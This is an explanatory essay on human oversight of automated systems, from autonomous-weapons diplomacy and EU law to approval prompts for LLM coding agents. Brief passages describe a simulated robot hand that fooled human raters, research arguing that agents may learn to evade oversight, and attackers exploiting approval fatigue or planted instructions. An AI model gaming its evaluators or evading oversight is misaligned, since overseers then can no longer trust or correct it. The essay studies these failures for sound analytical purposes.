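| November 2013 | Article 36's memorandum | "meaningful human control over individual attacks" |
| November 2019 | Guiding principles | Human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons; "human-machine interaction" |
| December 2025 | Draft of an agreed text | "context-appropriate human judgement and control" |
| July 2026 | Draft report | "human judgement and control" |
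| September 2026 | Report adopted by consensus | "control and human judgment" |

The 2019 principles were the first text on which the members agreed. Article 36 (2019) noted that they added only one paragraph to the previous year's version. Under that paragraph, human-machine interaction could take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life and should ensure compliance with the law. A commander's study of a target and the press of a fire button both count as human-machine interaction.

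A group of government experts then worked on a more detailed text. In 2025 its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, asked members about the timing of human control. One question was whether people could exercise control before the system selects and engages a target, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, a newsletter by disarmament campaigners.

The draft that followed, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* recorded that In den Bosch had moved this phrase from the part of the draft on existing law to the part on duties specific to autonomous weapons. This made the phrase look more like a new requirement, which several governments did not want.

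In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch was willing to accept either phrase but wanted an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack such control. It also objected that the December draft had dropped a requirement that a weapon's effects be predictable and explainable to the people responsible for using it.

By July 2026 the draft report listed specific measures under judgement and control. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supported keeping some of them, including assurances that only a human can change the weapon's targets and mission, and an ability to deactivate it. A weapon with a fire button could meet both of these requirements even if its operator were uninformed.

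The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, supported the July draft as a basis for a treaty but wanted two additions. One, proposed in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), was a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC found it hard to imagine realistic fighting in which such weapons would not risk hitting civilians, or soldiers who were wounded or surrendering.

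The ICRC's other proposal would restrict autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. The commander would need to know less at the moment of attack, because the military status of these objects does not depend on how they are being used. A bus that carries soldiers in the morning, for example, may be an ordinary bus again by the time a weapon finds it. The restriction would not help if the weapon's sensors mistook a bus for a tank.

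### The last session under the 2024–2026 mandate

The experts held the final session of their three-year mandate from 31 August to 4 September 2026. The UN's disarmament office lists a side event that week on "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" (UNODA, 2026). In the session itself, the experts argued over a proposal by In den Bosch to replace "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgment". This account of the debate comes from the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript that is not an official record.

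In the new word order, "human" describes only the judgement. Israel supported the change because the old phrase could suggest that someone had to control the weapon continuously. It argued that people can also exercise judgement when they design a system, set its limits, plan a mission and switch the weapon on. The United Kingdom, whose minister had promised human control in 2013, also supported the change. The British delegate said human mechanisms were only one part of the controls that might be needed to keep an attack lawful.

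Norway was reluctant and called the original phrase "already a major concession". Pakistan said that only people limit an area, set a target description or keep the ability to switch a weapon off. Attaching "human" only to judgement in the text might suggest that a machine could control itself.

In den Bosch's proposal allowed people to exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determined from the weapon's expected effects that using it would comply with the law. Pakistan saw a loophole in the word "provided", because a commander could satisfy the rule by deciding in good faith that a weapon would behave lawfully, even with no means of restraining it afterwards. In the fire-button case, the commander could make that decision in the morning and let anyone press the button later.

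Ireland offered wording that would close the loophole by requiring people to "retain the capacity to give effect" to their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore replied that this was impossible for air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and nobody has time to intervene meaningfully. Norway answered that the wording would not require constant control, only the ability to act on a judgement whenever the law required one.

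Norway's reading seems workable. A crew with seven seconds to stop a missile cannot reconsider each shot, but it can switch off an automatic gun when an airliner is due to pass. The reading's requirements are less clear for a drone that loses its radio link for an hour, since its commander may learn something important in that time and be unable to act on it.

The ICRC took a position close to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's and to Ekelhof's. In its view, the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, by anticipating, directing and limiting them. It did not think the law necessarily requires direct human control over the weapon itself, so the shell can be lawful even though nobody guides it.

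The ICRC insisted that the measures in the draft were a minimum, and pointed out that they were already undemanding because they set no maximum area or time. Israel, by contrast, described them as practical tools that might help in some circumstances. Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC wanted to restore a limit on the number of engagements, which the latest version had dropped. Norway explained that a weapon would then need a new authorisation after a certain number of attacks. Such a limit would have come closest to a measurable version of Article 36's "individual attacks". With a limit of one engagement, a drone carrying six missiles would need six human decisions to fire them all.

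In den Bosch also softened the requirement that people understand the weapon. According to the United Nations transcript for 3 September, he thought that such an understanding was "difficult to ensure", so the revised text required only that it be possible. Even if a weapon can be understood, an army can still issue it to someone who doesn't understand it.

One clarification from the last day was stricter. According to the United Nations transcript, In den Bosch said that a weapon still counts as a lethal autonomous system if the attacker names only a class of targets and leaves the weapon to find members of it. An attacker who picks out a particular formation, by contrast, has chosen a specific group of targets. By this reading, a weapon sent to find any tank in an area is autonomous.

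Türkiye then stated for the record that it did not regard "control and human judgment" as a new legal standard or as a demand for constant direct control over a weapon at every phase of its use.

The group adopted the report by consensus on 4 September. When In den Bosch presented it to the committee preparing the treaty's Review Conference, he listed a requirement of "control and human judgment" among the report's elements, so the new word order had survived. The United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, records Austria's complaint that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute. Russia called human control an important element of compliance with the law and added that each state should decide on its forms and methods, which means a state could count a fire button as human control.

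### The Review Conference of November 2026

The conference ended in Geneva on 21 November. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers prevented a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law covered the weapons. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the effort for a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

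The members agreed that the expert group should "elaborate" an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. They put off deciding whether it would be binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate, and repeated its call for rules that preserve "meaningful human control".

A binding protocol would oblige the states that joined it to follow its provisions on control, while a non-binding framework could use the same words but let each government decide how far to follow them. The choice may also affect the wording, because governments that accepted a phrase in September on the understanding that it created no new duties could reopen negotiations on it if it were about to become law. The experts are to draft the provisions first and then recommend one form or the other.

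## The human as reviewer of an algorithm's decision, 1993 to 2026

While diplomats debated weapons, the human in the loop also took on two civilian roles. In machine learning, people taught an algorithm by supplying examples or ratings, which shaped the system before anyone used it. Under European law, people reviewed what an algorithm had decided about someone's loan, job or benefits. This second role assumes that a person can catch the system's mistakes afterwards.

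### Teaching the algorithm

Anderson and Fort found the phrase used for someone who trains an algorithm as early as 1993. To build a spam filter, for example, people label several thousand messages as spam or not spam, and the program adjusts itself until its labels mostly match theirs. In a variation called active learning, the program selects the messages whose classification is least certain, and a person labels only those.

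Labels work badly when nobody can write down the right answer. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had people watch pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and choose the better one. A second program, the reward model, learned to give each clip a score $r$ that predicted these choices:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

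If clip A scores one point more than clip B, the model predicts a 73% chance that a person will prefer A. With a three-point lead, the chance is 95%. The robot then repeated the movements that raised its score, and it learned a backflip from about 900 human choices, which took a person less than an hour to make.

The raters could judge only what they saw. In one experiment, a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, which made it look as if it were grasping the object. The raters took this for a real grasp, much as the operators at Three Mile Island took an indicator light to mean that a valve had closed.

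OpenAI applied the method to language models in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), using about 40 contractors to write and rank answers. People preferred the resulting model's answers to those of a model more than 100 times larger that had not been trained this way. The contractors strongly influenced the model's behaviour, but they did not see what it later told users and could not stop it.

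### More than a token gesture

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in the EU since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. Bird & Bird's *Article 29 Working Party Guidelines on Automated Decision-Making and Profiling* explains that regulators read this as a ban with three exceptions. An organisation may automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, the law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

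A human can therefore take part before the decision is made, which can put it outside the ban because it is no longer solely automated, or hear an appeal afterwards.

The ban covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, so a company could try to avoid it by paying a clerk to approve whatever the computer recommends. The Article 29 Working Party, made up of the EU's national data protection regulators, tried to prevent this in its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017). The guidelines required review to be more than a token gesture and to come from "someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision". According to IAPP's *WP29 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR*, a company is still subject to Article 22 if its staff rubber-stamp automatically generated profiles. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Article 29 Working Party Releases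 Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling* adds that the reviewer should assess all the relevant data, including anything new supplied by the person the decision affects.

This standard is close to meaningful human control over weapons, and the person at Article 36's fire button would not meet it because they lack information. It is also hard to check from outside, because a careless reviewer of a bad algorithm could uphold 99% of refusals, just as a careful reviewer of a good one could.

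In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice limited the legal effect of having a human make the final decision. A German bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor credit score from the agency SCHUFA, which argued that it only produced scores and that the bank made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Like Ekelhof in writing about military targeting, the court focused on the earlier step that mostly settles the outcome.

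Britain has since loosened its version with new rules that took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes them as a change from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". More British companies can now fully automate a decision, and the human's main job moves from taking part in the decision to responding when someone challenges it.

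The older standard had not worked well in practice. The British regulator, the ICO, questioned more than 30 employers about automated recruitment. A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations* reports that the ICO found employers often relied solely on the tools, without effective human oversight. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also reports evidence that organisations apply "meaningful human involvement" inconsistently.

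### The EU expert group's definitions

In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission issued ethics guidelines for AI that gave the loop phrases new definitions:

| Term | What people can do | Example for a bank's loan program |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Intervene in every decision cycle | An officer can change any decision |
| Human on the loop | Intervene in the design of the system and monitor its operation | Staff choose the data it uses and watch its refusal rate |
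| Human in command | Oversee the system's overall activity and effects on society, and decide when and how to use it | The board decides whether to use it for mortgages at all |

Under the military definition, a weapon with a human in the loop needs a person's permission to act. The expert group required only that a person be able to intervene, so a loan program that acts unless an officer objects would count as having a human in the loop. The group's human on the loop can also redesign the system, rather than only watch and stop it as in the military definition. The group thought that human intervention in every decision cycle was often neither possible nor desirable.

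Anderson and Fort objected that "in command" is too broad to address the hard questions about how people and machines work together. But the term covers the decision whether to use the system at all, which the other two terms leave out.

### Article 14, duty by duty

The EU's AI Act of 2024 uses the broader term "human oversight". Article 14 applies to high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the amended text, lists five things the overseer must be able to do. The summary below condenses them, using a program that ranks job applicants as the example.

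| Duty | Example |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Know that the program does badly with career breaks, and notice when it starts rejecting everyone from one college |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Remember that a low rank makes an application look worse |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know whether a score of 80 means an 80% chance of success or a place in the top fifth |
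| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Interview someone the program ranked last |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Halt the program before it sends any more rejections |

The provider, usually the company that developed the system, has to make all this possible by building measures into the product or specifying them for the customer to carry out. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the customer, called the deployer, to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

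These rules give the overseer abilities but leave the legal duties with the two organisations. This is sensible because an employee cannot redesign the product or hire a second reviewer. But the provider only has to enable the overseer to "remain aware" of automation bias, and the complacency experiments showed that experts become complacent as well as novices. An employer could regularly warn its staff about the bias and still have reviewers who agree with nearly all of the system's decisions.

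Human confirmation is mandatory only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement if they consider it disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum, where a false match can do a great deal of harm.

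For other systems, Article 14 does not specify how much the person has to contribute. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses the theory of computation to separate three arrangements. With a route planner, a driver who can only accept or reject one route is doing "trivial monitoring", because nothing the driver does changes the calculation. A driver who picks from several routes completes the calculation, which the paper calls an endpoint action. In an involved interaction, the driver and the program exchange questions and answers, and the program may end up suggesting the train instead of a driving route. The paper argues that the law should recognise the differences between these arrangements. It also finds that more exchanges give people more influence but make it harder to say who was responsible for the result.

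"Trivial" here describes only the calculation. An official whose only power is to block a wrongful benefit cut still does something important by blocking it.

### A later start and a draft standard

None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses such as recruitment and credit, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by their own EU safety laws, the date is now 2 August 2028. The regulation cites delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities as the reasons.

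A system already on the market before the relevant date stays exempt until its design changes significantly. An employer could therefore buy a recruitment program without Article 14 features in 2028 if the seller first marketed that model before the 2027 deadline and has not significantly changed it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The same regulation weakened a general duty to train staff, and employers no longer have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of AI literacy, although the separate requirement for competent overseers remains.

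Standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. In August 2026 DIN, the German standards body, published the English draft of a European standard on human oversight, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Its contents list includes the time available to react, overload, and cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. It also includes testing for automation bias, which is more demanding for a provider than making people aware of the bias. The draft divides oversight into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring.

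Nuclear and process engineers worked on these subjects and settled on figures such as 30 minutes to respond or ten alarms in ten minutes. A standard that required providers to justify a reaction time for each use would give Article 14 something comparable. DIN took comments until 7 October. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary fast track in which a draft that gets a positive response can skip the formal vote, and the drafters deal with comments in the next version.

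### Fitting the law to agents

Article 14 suits a program that produces one score for one person to consider. An LLM agent that handles hiring might read 300 applications, search the web, message candidates and book interviews, and an overseer cannot "reverse" a rejection email that a candidate has already read.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the EU AI Act covers agents even though it does not define them, and that the duties that apply depend on what the agent does. An agent that screens job applicants is high-risk, while one that summarises documents usually is not. The July 2026 amendment mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of technology codes for the bodies that assess products.

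Nannini and colleagues argue that an agent may have learned in training to evade oversight, for example because evasion earned a higher reward, and may then do so even when its instructions forbid it. They conclude that controls have to be outside the model. If an agent only needs to read email, its connection to the mailbox should not let it send or delete anything. They also argue that reviewing an action afterwards is not enough when it cannot be undone and the remaining risk is unacceptable. Such actions need a confirmation prompt or some other way to intervene in time. To limit delays, they suggest holding only the steps that depend on the action while the agent carries on with the rest.

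Nannini and colleagues do not read Article 14 as requiring approval for every action, because it requires only what is "appropriate and proportionate". They are much stricter about agents whose behaviour changes after testing, for instance as they build up memories. They argue that a high-risk agent cannot meet the Act's requirements if its provider cannot trace such changes. This seems right for oversight in particular, since nobody can understand a system's limits if those limits have changed without anyone noticing.

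Data protection regulators have been quicker to give practical advice. In February 2026 Spain's data protection authority advised that an agent should not combine three things without human oversight: reading untrusted input, accessing sensitive data, and taking actions that affect people. An email assistant that reads messages from strangers, searches the whole inbox and sends replies does all three.

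### Whether review improves decisions

The law is based on the assumption that a competent person with enough authority will improve an algorithm's decisions. Ben Green tested this assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 policies. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some emphasized the official's discretion, and some required meaningful human input. Green concluded that the evidence did not support the belief that people could perform the oversight these policies assigned to them. The promise of oversight could also make a faulty algorithm seem acceptable and shield the agency and the vendor from blame.

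Some arithmetic shows why review is harder than it sounds. Suppose an algorithm gets 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions wrong. A reviewer reverses 40 of the 100 wrong decisions, but also 5% of the 900 right ones. That removes 40 errors and adds 45, so the total rises to 105. In general, review reduces errors only if

$$\frac{h}{f} > \frac{1-e}{e}$$

where $e$ is the algorithm's error rate, $h$ is the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer reverses and $f$ is the share of right decisions that the reviewer reverses. With an error rate of 10%, the reviewer has to be more than nine times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a right one. With an error rate of 2%, the figure is 49. A better algorithm therefore needs a more discerning reviewer. (The sum treats all errors as equally bad, which they often are not.)

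Experiments suggest that many people review algorithms' decisions poorly. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Yiling Chen had 554 online workers predict whether criminal defendants would fail to appear in court or be arrested again before trial. People who saw an algorithm's risk score still predicted less accurately than the algorithm alone, and they could not judge how accurate the algorithm was. The scores also raised their estimates for Black defendants and lowered them for white ones. The participants were not judges, and their predictions did not affect anyone's freedom.

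Professionals did poorly in another test, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. After ten correct suggestions, the radiologists read 40 images, 12 of them with wrong suggestions. The least experienced classified about 80% correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Across all 40 images, the most experienced were right about 71% of the time, hardly better than the 70% they would have got by accepting every suggestion. The experiment shows how strongly a suggestion can sway a specialist, but it cannot give the error rate in a clinic, because a real screening tool should be wrong less often.

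Human review reduced racial disparities in investigations at a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. An algorithm there uses public records to score each report of possible abuse or neglect from 1 to 20, and a worker decides whether to investigate. For *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues analysed four years of decisions and interviewed the workers. The investigation rates for Black and white children differed by 9 percentage points, and would have differed by 20 if the county had followed the algorithm alone. The findings on the accuracy of the workers' decisions were mixed.

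A software fault that made the program display some wrong scores at the same hotline gave more direct evidence. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they did not know about the fault and sometimes needed a supervisor's permission to override it.

The hotline workers had heard the caller's allegation, which was information the algorithm didn't have. The Patriot crews of 2003 had no such independent information, and the online workers in Green and Chen's experiment had little beyond what the algorithm used. Access to independent information probably explains more of the difference than authority or good intentions do.

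Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The combination tended to beat both when people alone were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. As AI improves, it will be the better of the two on more decisions. Green proposes requiring agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and to submit that evidence to public review.

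### Who takes the blame, and who can appeal

A reviewer who cannot improve a decision may still be useful to the organisation as someone to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's account, the nearest human takes the blame and so protects the reputation of a technology they had little control over. One of her cases was Three Mile Island, where several investigations blamed the operators.

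Operators can still be at fault under this idea. In March 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The safety driver, who had been watching a television programme on a phone, was clearly at fault and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. But Uber had switched off the car's original emergency braking during automated driving and had cut the crew from two people to one. That left one person to spend hours watching a system that rarely needed intervention, a task that decades of research had shown people do badly.

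Article 26 reduces this danger by making employers responsible for choosing and supporting the reviewer. But an employer can still blame a trained reviewer who had a working stop button and did not press it.

One reply to Green and Elish is that review has purposes besides accuracy. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine roles for the human, including correcting errors and respecting the dignity of the person affected. That person may reasonably want someone to hear their case and give a reason, even if the answer stays the same. The dignity argument works only if the reviewer listens and does not just read out the computer's answer.

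An appeal can also be more accurate than a routine check. People appeal mostly when they think something has gone wrong, and they can bring evidence the algorithm never had, such as a payslip that corrects the income on file. If 40% of appealed decisions are wrong, a reviewer corrects more errors than they introduce as long as they are more than one and a half times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a right one. When the rate was 10%, they had to be more than nine times as likely. Reviewers also have fewer cases to read. But people who don't know about a decision, or can't face contesting it, get no review.

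Appeals also require a decision that someone can undo. A bank can grant a loan a month late, but a payment or database deletion made by an agent is harder to reverse. For such actions, agent developers mostly moved the human's decision to just before the agent acts.

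## Approving an LLM agent's actions one by one, 2023 to 2026

Many developers built their LLM agents to work at level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the machine acts only after a person approves. Each request for permission is called an approval prompt. This is manageable when an agent acts a few times a day, but by 2026 some people were receiving hundreds of prompts a day.

### How an agent works

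A large language model only produces text. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, use the word "harness" for the software around the model, which turns some of that text into actions. An agent typically works in a cycle:

1. The user states a goal.
2. The model writes a plan, or just decides on a first step.
3. The model writes a tool call, a piece of text in a fixed format that names a tool, such as a terminal or a browser, and what to do with it.
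4. The harness carries out the call and adds the result to the text the model reads next.
5. The model compares the result with the goal, then either writes another tool call or stops.

Steps 3 to 5 form a control loop in which the model replaces the wartime gunner. The person supplies the target, and the loop can run without them.

Designers can bring the person back in several ways. The harness can hold a tool call until the user approves it, which prevents a mistake if the user notices it. It can let the agent finish and then show the user what changed, which may be enough for a code edit but not for a sent email. Or it can interrupt the user only when a warning sign appears, such as an attempt to read a file of passwords, but this requires software that recognises the sign. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), which studied oversight in scientific settings, divides the work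 into auditing afterwards, monitoring in real time, and steering.

### One coding task

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to correct the way a program prints dates and then rebuild it. Under the default settings described in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), the agent can read files freely but needs approval to edit them or run commands. The session might go like this:

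1. The agent searches the project and reads the file that formats dates. The user sees no prompt.
2. The agent proposes changing three lines. The prompt shows the old lines and the new ones.
3. The agent proposes running the project's tests. The prompt shows the command.
4. The tests fail because of leftover files from an earlier build. The agent proposes the command `make clean && make`, which normally deletes those files and rebuilds the program. The prompt shows the command.

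The user can judge the edit in step 2 because the prompt contains the whole change. The command in step 4 is harder to judge because what "clean" does depends on the Makefile, a file of build instructions inside the project. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two example projects in which the user would see the same command. It deletes only the build folder in one project, but deletes the source code and its version history in the other.

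The valve light at Three Mile Island had a similar fault, since it showed only the command and operators had to infer the effect. Wu and colleagues also recorded an agent running a script whose name suggested that it checked the outside code a project relies on. In an isolated test environment, the script read a file of passwords and tried to connect to the internet. Neither action was visible in the command.

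The prompt may also leave out whether a backup exists, what the agent plans to do next, and whether the action stems from an instruction that a stranger planted in a web page. A programmer could check the Makefile in about a minute, but would have to do this for every such command. Someone who uses the agent because they cannot program may not be able to check at all.

### The user as overseer

Most people who approve an agent's actions have had no training in oversight, unlike reactor operators or the competent overseers that the EU's AI Act will require. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the overseer is now often the user, who also wants the task finished. When users refuse an action, they delay their own work.

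Mitchell and colleagues trace this role to three traditions. In aviation, a person watches an automatic system to prevent harm. In the debate over autonomous weapons, a person authorises an action. In machine learning, a person's responses train the system. One click on an approval prompt can serve all three purposes, but it may serve them badly. If a hurried user approves the command that deletes the source code, the user has authorised the harm instead of preventing it. If the developer later trains the model on approvals, the model also learns that the deletion was a good step.

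### Proposals for when to ask

Many of these problems were already clear in 2023, when OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* recommended keeping a "human-in-the-loop" to approve decisions too important to delegate, such as a large, irreversible payment. The paper also noted that users need enough context to understand what they are approving, and that someone with many actions to approve has little time for each. It mentioned minimum review times as a possible way to keep users from becoming a "rubber stamp".

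OpenAI also suggested that an agent could stop at intervals until a person reviewed and reauthorised it, much as the Pentagon's 2012 directive required a weapon to stop or request further input when its allotted time ended. The agent could also keep a record of its actions for the user to read later. Actions that people could review only afterwards would have to be easier to reverse than those that needed approval. Under this rule, an agent could edit files without asking if the project kept earlier versions, but would have to ask before deleting the version history.

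In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Feng, McDonald and Zhang proposed a scale of agent autonomy based on the user's role. They illustrated every level with the same task, writing a report on the use of generative AI in the United States.

| Level | User's role | What the user does | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work, and calls on the agent for help | Searches for reports while the agent suggests search terms |
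| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time | Analyses the data while the agent summarises reports |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and direction but cannot take over directly | Tells the agent to leave out the data analysis for now |
| 4 | Approver | Responds when the agent is stuck or needs consent | Supplies a password and confirms the report's format |
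| 5 | Observer | Watches a log and can only switch the agent off | Receives the finished report |

They mainly argue that autonomy is a design decision separate from ability, since a developer can require a very capable agent to consult its user at every step. The top two levels of the scale may differ little, because an agent that needs only one click before it can do something dangerous is almost as risky as one that needs none.

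Giving a whole agent one number causes the same problem as it did with the 1978 scale, because the user's role can vary by action. In the coding task, the user could be a consultant on the plan, an approver of the commands and an observer of the file reads within a few minutes. Users can also change the level by switching off the approval prompts. Feng, McDonald and Zhang want independent bodies to certify the highest level at which an agent may operate, which would presumably require testing each agent with its loosest settings.

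Companies have defined the approver's role in different ways. Amazon Web Services' Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents, has two tiers of human validation, called user confirmation and return of control. With user confirmation, a person accepts or rejects the proposed action. With return of control, the person can also change the details or add information before the action is taken. If an agent proposes a refund of $500 when the customer is owed $50, the person can only block the refund under user confirmation, but can correct the amount under return of control. OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch it on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks.

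Public documents describe what agents can do more often than where people can stop them. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 research papers, technical documents and other public sources on agents. Of these, 40 clearly showed how the agent used tools, but only 6 clearly showed where its checkpoints were. The sample was not random, and developers may have controls they have not described publicly. The position of a checkpoint matters because one that comes after a payment "records consent too late", as Shi and DiFranzo put it.

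### What users do with the prompts

The often-cited figure that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (early 2026). In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* gave a figure of 97%. Neither article explains how the company counted, so the difference may not reflect a change in behaviour.

A high approval rate does not prove that people have stopped reading the commands. If 97% of the commands were harmless and users refused the other 3%, their reviews would be perfect. Anthropic also reports that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. This could mean that they read plans more carefully than commands, but they may also have more reasons to reject a plan, such as that it isn't what they wanted.

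Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers is better evidence. The testers worked on coding tasks in a special environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

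The testers may have been less careful than they would be with their own code. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to show that prompts work badly, because the article announced an automatic check that would replace most of them. But testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session, which is hard to explain by the unfamiliar environment alone. Commenting on the result, the programmer Simon Willison said that confirmation fatigue is real and that he could easily believe constant requests to click "OK" would not keep people safe.

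The decline resembles the one in Mackworth's experiments, and its cause is just as uncertain, because Anthropic did not report how often testers refused harmless commands.

According to Anthropic, by June 2026 nearly half of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let some commands run without an approval prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. The 97% approval rate therefore covers only the actions for which users still saw a prompt.

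In responses to a US government consultation in 2026, Anthropic and Perplexity called approval fatigue a core security vulnerability, and Microsoft argued that agents should refer only higher-impact or uncertain actions to people. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to cause approval fatigue on purpose, for example by flooding someone with harmless requests before a harmful one.

### From approving to interrupting

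People also supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among users with 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with about ten sessions. A turn, the period from when the agent starts working until it stops, had a median length of about 45 seconds.

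Anthropic took this to mean that experienced users were still supervising the agent, but had moved from approving each step to intervening when something went wrong. The Decoder, a technology news site, put more weight on the fact that users gave the agent much more freedom but intervened only a little more. Users who stop approving each step can be expected to interrupt somewhat more, since they no longer get a prompt at which to say no. The most experienced users may also have differed from the start. The study covered people who had joined in the previous five months, and those who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged about five a day.

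The reasons people gave for interrupting give some support to both readings. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, which is a kind of oversight. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic used Claude to sort the reasons. The data cannot show how often users should have interrupted but did not.

An agent that asks for clarification when it is unsure can reduce the need for users to interrupt. Anthropic found that Claude Code paused for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and that it paused more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the simplest. By contrast, *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, found that in its Claude Code sessions users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, while the agent asked for clarification in about 3%. The two studies covered different groups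 of users, which may explain the disagreement. Because the results conflict, people should not count on the agent to notice its own uncertainty.

In *SWE-chat*, users were more likely to correct the agent after it had finished than to interrupt it. Correcting it afterwards works if nobody has used the code yet. But code that users had left entirely to the agent introduced security vulnerabilities at about 3.8 times the rate of code that people wrote alone. Differences between projects may explain part of the gap, but it suggests that users' corrections miss many vulnerabilities.

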